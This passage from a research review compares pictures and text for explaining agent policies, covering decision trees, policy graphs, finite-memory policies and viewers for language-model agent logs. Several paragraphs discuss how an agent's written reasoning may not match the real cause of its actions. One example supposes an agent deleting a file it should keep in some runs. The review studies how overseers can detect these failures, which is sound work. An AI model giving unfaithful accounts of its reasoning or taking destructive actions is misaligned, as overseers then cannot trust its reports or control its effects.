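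Text explanations can also come from an inaccurate model of the policy, such as the causal models that Madumal and colleagues tried on the taxi problem. A template would make the model's wrong predictions sound as certain as its correct ones.

The risk is greater when a language model writes the explanation. The language model and the policy are usually separate programs, so the language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. If the agent is itself a language model, its stated reason is another output and may not match the process that led to the action. Readers may not notice the mismatch, just as the study by Zhang and colleagues showed they may not notice invented facts.

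A picture tends to show where its information comes from, such as a square on the grid or a branch of a tree. But this helps only readers who check, and a saliency map gives them little to check. Readers can test the claim in a sentence directly, as with the passenger at Yellow, but they have to put a bright patch into words before they can test it.

### Testing fidelity separately from ease

Ratings of effort can't replace a test of fidelity for either medium. The right test depends on what the explanation contains:

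| Explanation | Check against the policy |
|---|---|
| Rules, drawn or written | Compare the predicted action with the agent's action in every state, or in a large sample |
| Stated reason | Change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes |
| Saliency map | Turn the bright areas into a claim about behaviour, then change the game |
| Projection | Compare neighbours in the picture with the nearest states in the original features |
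| Video summary | Compare how often a behaviour appears in the clips and in the full record |

Readers can draw a false conclusion from a true explanation, as with the taxi and Green, so researchers still need a prediction test even when an explanation passes such a check. They should also record how sure people are of each answer.

Recent evaluations seldom combine these measurements. In 2026, Boggess and colleagues scored people's answers about teams of robots but did not measure workload. Fernandes and Sardinha measured workload and game scores but did not ask players to predict what the agent would do. An experiment could give people either a correct explanation or one with a deberate error, as a picture or as text, and ask them to predict the agent's actions and rate their effort and confidence. If people found the faulty explanations just as easy and were just as sure of their predictions,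 they could not have used ease or confidence to detect the errors. Comparing the two formats would show whether people notice errors more often in pictures or in text.

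## Large policies and long agent records

The direct comparisons of pictures and text used small policies. The taxi had 500 states, and the highway car's tree had seven tests. No study repeated its comparison with a much larger policy, so experiments have not shown whether pictures keep their advantage as policies grow. Counting conditions, as with the warehouse robot, gives a first idea of whether they do.

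### A tree of depth ten

A complete tree of depth ten has 1,023 tests and 1,024 outcomes, and the equivalent list of rules has 10,240 conditions. To look up one state, a reader follows ten tests on the tree. On the list, the reader checks 1,028 conditions on average, dropping each rule at its first false condition. The tree saves about 99% of the steps, compared with 65% at depth three.

But a tree with 1,024 outcomes side by side is too wide to read on one screen. The students who tested PolicyExplainer had a screen 3,840 pixels wide, which would leave less than four pixels for each outcome. Readers would have to zoom in and scroll sideways while remembering which branch they were on, so they would still do much of the searching that Larkin and Simon expected a diagram to save. The nested outline is no easier to follow, at 2,046 lines or about 40 pages.

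Both forms therefore need someone to select what to show. Selecting is easy for a question about one state, because a program can draw or print the ten tests that apply. It is much harder for a question about the agent's general behavior, and every selection leaves out some of what the agent does.

### Selecting states and facts

The HIV policy in PolicyExplainer has infinitely many possible states because its six measurements vary continuously. Mishra and colleagues used the importance measure from HIGHLIGHTS to select the 568 most important states the agent had encountered. This leaves out patients for whom the choice of drug makes little difference and any the agent never encountered. The decision tree's reported fidelity of at least 99% presumably applies only to the selected states, so a doctor can't tell how accurate an explanation is for a patient whose measurements don't match one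 of them.

Even 568 states are too many to study one by one, so PolicyExplainer ranks them by how critical they are and lets the user page through the list. It measures how critical a state is as the highest Q-value minus the average Q-value of all actions. For the taxi one square south of Red, the six Q-values are 10, 9, 8, 8, 0 and 0, which gives 10 − 5.83 = 4.17. After the taxi moves to Red, where it should pick up the passenger, they are 11, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 1, which gives only 2.67. With Dietterich's rewards, the 20 states in which the taxi should pick up or put down a passenger all rank last, because only one action there is illegal instead of two, so a user who starts at the top and stops early would not see them.

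Displays of plans also become crowded. Kumar and colleagues judged Conductor, the plan display they simplified for VizXP, suitable only for the simplest problems. VizXP hides a fact's history until the user clicks, which makes room for longer plans but requires users to know when that history matters.

Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent*, found that showing every condition of every action was cluttered even for moderately sized problems. Their display, Fresco, is designed for a viewer who knows none of the conditions. It looks for the smallest set that would make the plan the best one and greys out the rest. In their example, this greyed out 11 of 30 conditions, leaving 19. The grey conditions do not matter for this plan, but another plan may fail because of them, so a viewer who wants to change the plan needs to see them. Several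 sets can also tie for smallest, and the display shows only one.

### Merging similar states

An abstract policy graph draws groups of similar states as nodes and the agent's steps between groups as arrows. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that builds one from states with yes-or-no features. The program first groups states by the action the policy takes. It then calculates how important each feature is within each group:

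I = |q₁ − q₀| · √(p₁ · p₀)

Here q₁ is the average future reward from states that have the feature, and q₀ is the average from those that don't. p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the group with and without the feature. The program finds the group with the most important feature, splits it in two by that feature, and repeats this until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold. Finally, it labels each arrow with the share of recorded steps that led from one group to the other.

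Topin and Veloso tested the program on an invented production task. In a small version, the agent has to make item 1, which uses up items 3 and 4, and making item 3 also uses up an item 4. Item 2 is of no use. The agent may or may not have items 2, 3 and 4, so there are eight states before it finishes, but four groups are enough to describe the policy:

| Has item 3 | Has item 4 | Action | Future reward |
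|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Make item 4 | −3 |
| No | Yes | Make item 3 | −2 |
| Yes | No | Make item 4 | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | Make item 1 | 0 |

The graph of these groups is a line from the first row to the last, which is easy to follow. But the agent makes item 4 in two of the groups, and the program separates those two only if the threshold is low enough. If the two are equally common, the importance of item 3 is 2 × √(½ × ½) = 1. With a higher threshold, the program keeps them together, and the graph shows that after making item 4 the agent makes item 3 half of the time and item 1 the other half. The choice looks random, although it depends entirely on whether the agent already has item 3.

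As the number of features in the tests rose from 5 to 30, the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, but the number of groups in the graph grew more slowly than the number of features. However, Topin and Veloso designed the tasks to take about twice as many actions as there were items, or about 60 for the largest task. They suggest that the size of a graph depends more on the number of actions needed to finish a task than on the number of states. A policy that needs different behaviour in thousands of situations would not produce such a small graph.

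Averaging also affects the graph's predictions. When actions had partly random results, its predictions of the agent's actions gradually became less accurate for steps further in the future. Topin and Veloso had not finished their user study when they published, so their results don't show how easily people can read the graphs. Readers also need to know what the states in a group have in common. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a later method, CAPS, that adds a sentence explaining this to each group.

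### Splitting a policy into small trees

Some agents can't see their whole situation and need memory to act well. A mouse that sees only the walls around it, for example, may have to turn left in one corridor and right in another that looks the same. A finite-memory policy handles this with a limited number of modes. Each mode has one table for choosing actions and another for switching modes.

Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, replace each table with a decision tree that gives exactly the same results. Unlike a graph of merged states, the trees keep all of the policy's behaviour. On one set of test problems, the trees for switching modes were 13.5 times smaller than the tables on average, and the trees for actions were 1.7 times smaller.

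Readers lose sight of the policy as a whole. In one problem, a rover has to cross a 6 by 6 grid without running out of fuel. The tables for its policy have 50 rows for actions and 555 for switching modes. The trees are much shorter, and they show that the rover goes south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall. A person still has to realise that the rover is going in circles, returning to refuel until it reaches the next station. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that they worked out such summaries by hand, although they could not have done so from the tables.

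Trees intended to be small can also turn out large. In one problem, the trees for switching modes reduced 176,714 table rows to 19,551 nodes, which is still more than nine times as many as in a complete tree of depth ten. One way to shrink the trees is to let each mode hand over only to the one before it. For ten modes, this reduces the number of labels from 45 to 18 in the worst case, but a reader may then have to follow nine handovers to see where a single switch leads.

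Azeem and colleagues used tree size as a proxy for ease of understanding and did not test the trees on readers. They also note that a decision tree is equivalent to nested if–then–else code. Indented text would therefore shrink just as much, so these results support organising a policy better rather than showing it as a picture.

### Overview first, details on request

A display can also start with a summary and let the reader open the parts they want. If the tree of depth ten shows only its top three levels, the reader sees eight branches, each hiding 128 outcomes. To look up a particular state, the reader opens one branch and follows seven more tests. A reader who suspects a mistake but doesn't know where it is has to open 4.5 branches on average and look through about 512 outcomes.

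Azeem and colleagues favour hiding the lower levels because a tree has its most important tests near the top, meaning those that separate the actions well across the whole table. A rare exception, such as a drug that is dangerous for a few patients, tends to be near the bottom, where a reader who looks only at the overview will miss it. The overview could mark branches that contain unusual actions, but the designer would have to decide in advance what counts as unusual. Indented text can be folded in the same way, as in many code editors, so hiding the lower levels doesn't give pictures an advantage either.

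### Displays for the records of language-model agents

Agents built on language models leave records that are already text. A coding agent fixing a bug, for instance, writes some reasoning, calls a tool to open a file or run a test, reads the result and continues. The record of one run can be very long because it includes whatever the tools return.

*Agent ATO* (2026) presents a display that draws each interaction as a rectangle in a row from left to right. Below the full row are four copies, each highlighting one kind of step (discovery, reading, writing or execution) and leaving the others grey. A developer can see at a glance whether the agent ran anything after it changed the code. A graph underneath separates the amount of text the model wrote from the amount the tools returned. A rectangle's position shows only its order, so a step that took an hour may be right next to one that took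 a second, even though the row looks like a timeline.

*TraceView* (2026) describes a graph of the steps taken by agents that repair programs. Users sort actions into categories such as "Locate" and "Run tests", and label the relations between steps with terms such as "Repetition" or "Contradiction". They can then filter the graph and click on a node for details. These labels could save later readers a lot of work, but they are one person's interpretation of the record, and readers can't check them without going back to the text.

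### Comparisons with plain text

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) compares one such display, VibeTrace, with the ordinary logs of the coding agent OpenCode in a controlled study. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered questions about ten records from real coding sessions. They were right 95% of the time with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs, and took an average of 44.0 seconds with VibeTrace and 99.7 with the logs. The time saved suggests that the display took less effort. But the study tested only one program's logs, and a better text display may be possible.

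The evidence from *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) is weaker. Participants had ten minutes to complete five search tasks on 25 records. With a command-line viewer, they gave 2 correct answers in 25 attempts. They rated the graphical viewer between 8 and 9 out of 10, but they always used it second, after practising on the same tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that the tasks may have favoured visual search. *Graph of Trace* (2026) relies on ratings from experts, who gave its graph 4.43 for interpretability but scored raw logs and code on a different measure, usability, at 2.51.

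*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several formats for presenting the same content. A language model had produced step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, and most of the solutions contained a deliberate error. The analysis covers 125 students, who each checked ten solutions in one format and identified any faulty step they found.

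| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Identifying the faulty step is a better test, and students did this significantly better with every interactive format than with plain text.

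Most of that improvement came from interactive text, which raised the share of faulty steps identified by 13.2 percentage points. The graph added another 5.9. All three interactive formats placed a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour, and most showed one step at a time. The verdicts did not differ significantly between the three formats. The study therefore mainly supports organising text better, much like the indentation results.

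Zhou and colleagues used response time as a proxy for effort. Participants took about seven seconds less per solution with the graph, but times varied widely (standard deviation about 40 seconds), and no format was significantly faster than another. The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and times. Three sets of data are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors.

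### From one record to a policy

Checking a solution and understanding a policy are different tasks. The solutions had four to seven steps, and students could check them with arithmetic or solve the problem themselves and compare. Someone who has found the faulty step still doesn't know whether the model would make the same mistake on another problem. Similarly, a developer who finds out why a coding agent failed on one run has learned about only that trajectory. Even for the taxi, a ten-action trip passes through only ten of the 500 states. For a language-model agent, the state includes all the text it has read so far, so nobody can list or draw all the states.

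Comparing many runs comes closer to explaining a policy. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a tool that runs each of several language models 20 times on a task and draws every run as a tree of attempts. In one example, one model tended to write code with more bugs, while another's code took longer to run. Such a comparison is a kind of global explanation, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent deletes a file it should keep in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 runs will show it.

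No controlled study appears to have shown people a language-model agent's records as text or as a picture and then had them predict what the agent will do in a new task. It also seems that no study has compared abstract policy graphs, or policies split into small trees, with equally well-organised text. The evidence that displays help people read long records therefore doesn't show whether displays help people understand large policies.

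Records of language-model agents also contain the reasons the model gives for its actions, which may not be the real causes. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues titled "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think". A display that draws an arrow from the reasoning to the action can make a written reason look like the cause. TraceView lets users label a relation "No influence", but they have only the text to judge by.

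Tool calls and their results are more reliable than what the model writes about them, because the log records whether the agent actually ran a test. Researchers can test a written reason much as they would test the taxi's, by removing or changing it and letting the agent continue from the same point. Suppose a coding agent writes that a test fails because of a missing import, and then adds the import. If it adds the import just as often without that sentence, the sentence was not necessary for the action, even if a graph clearly connects the two.
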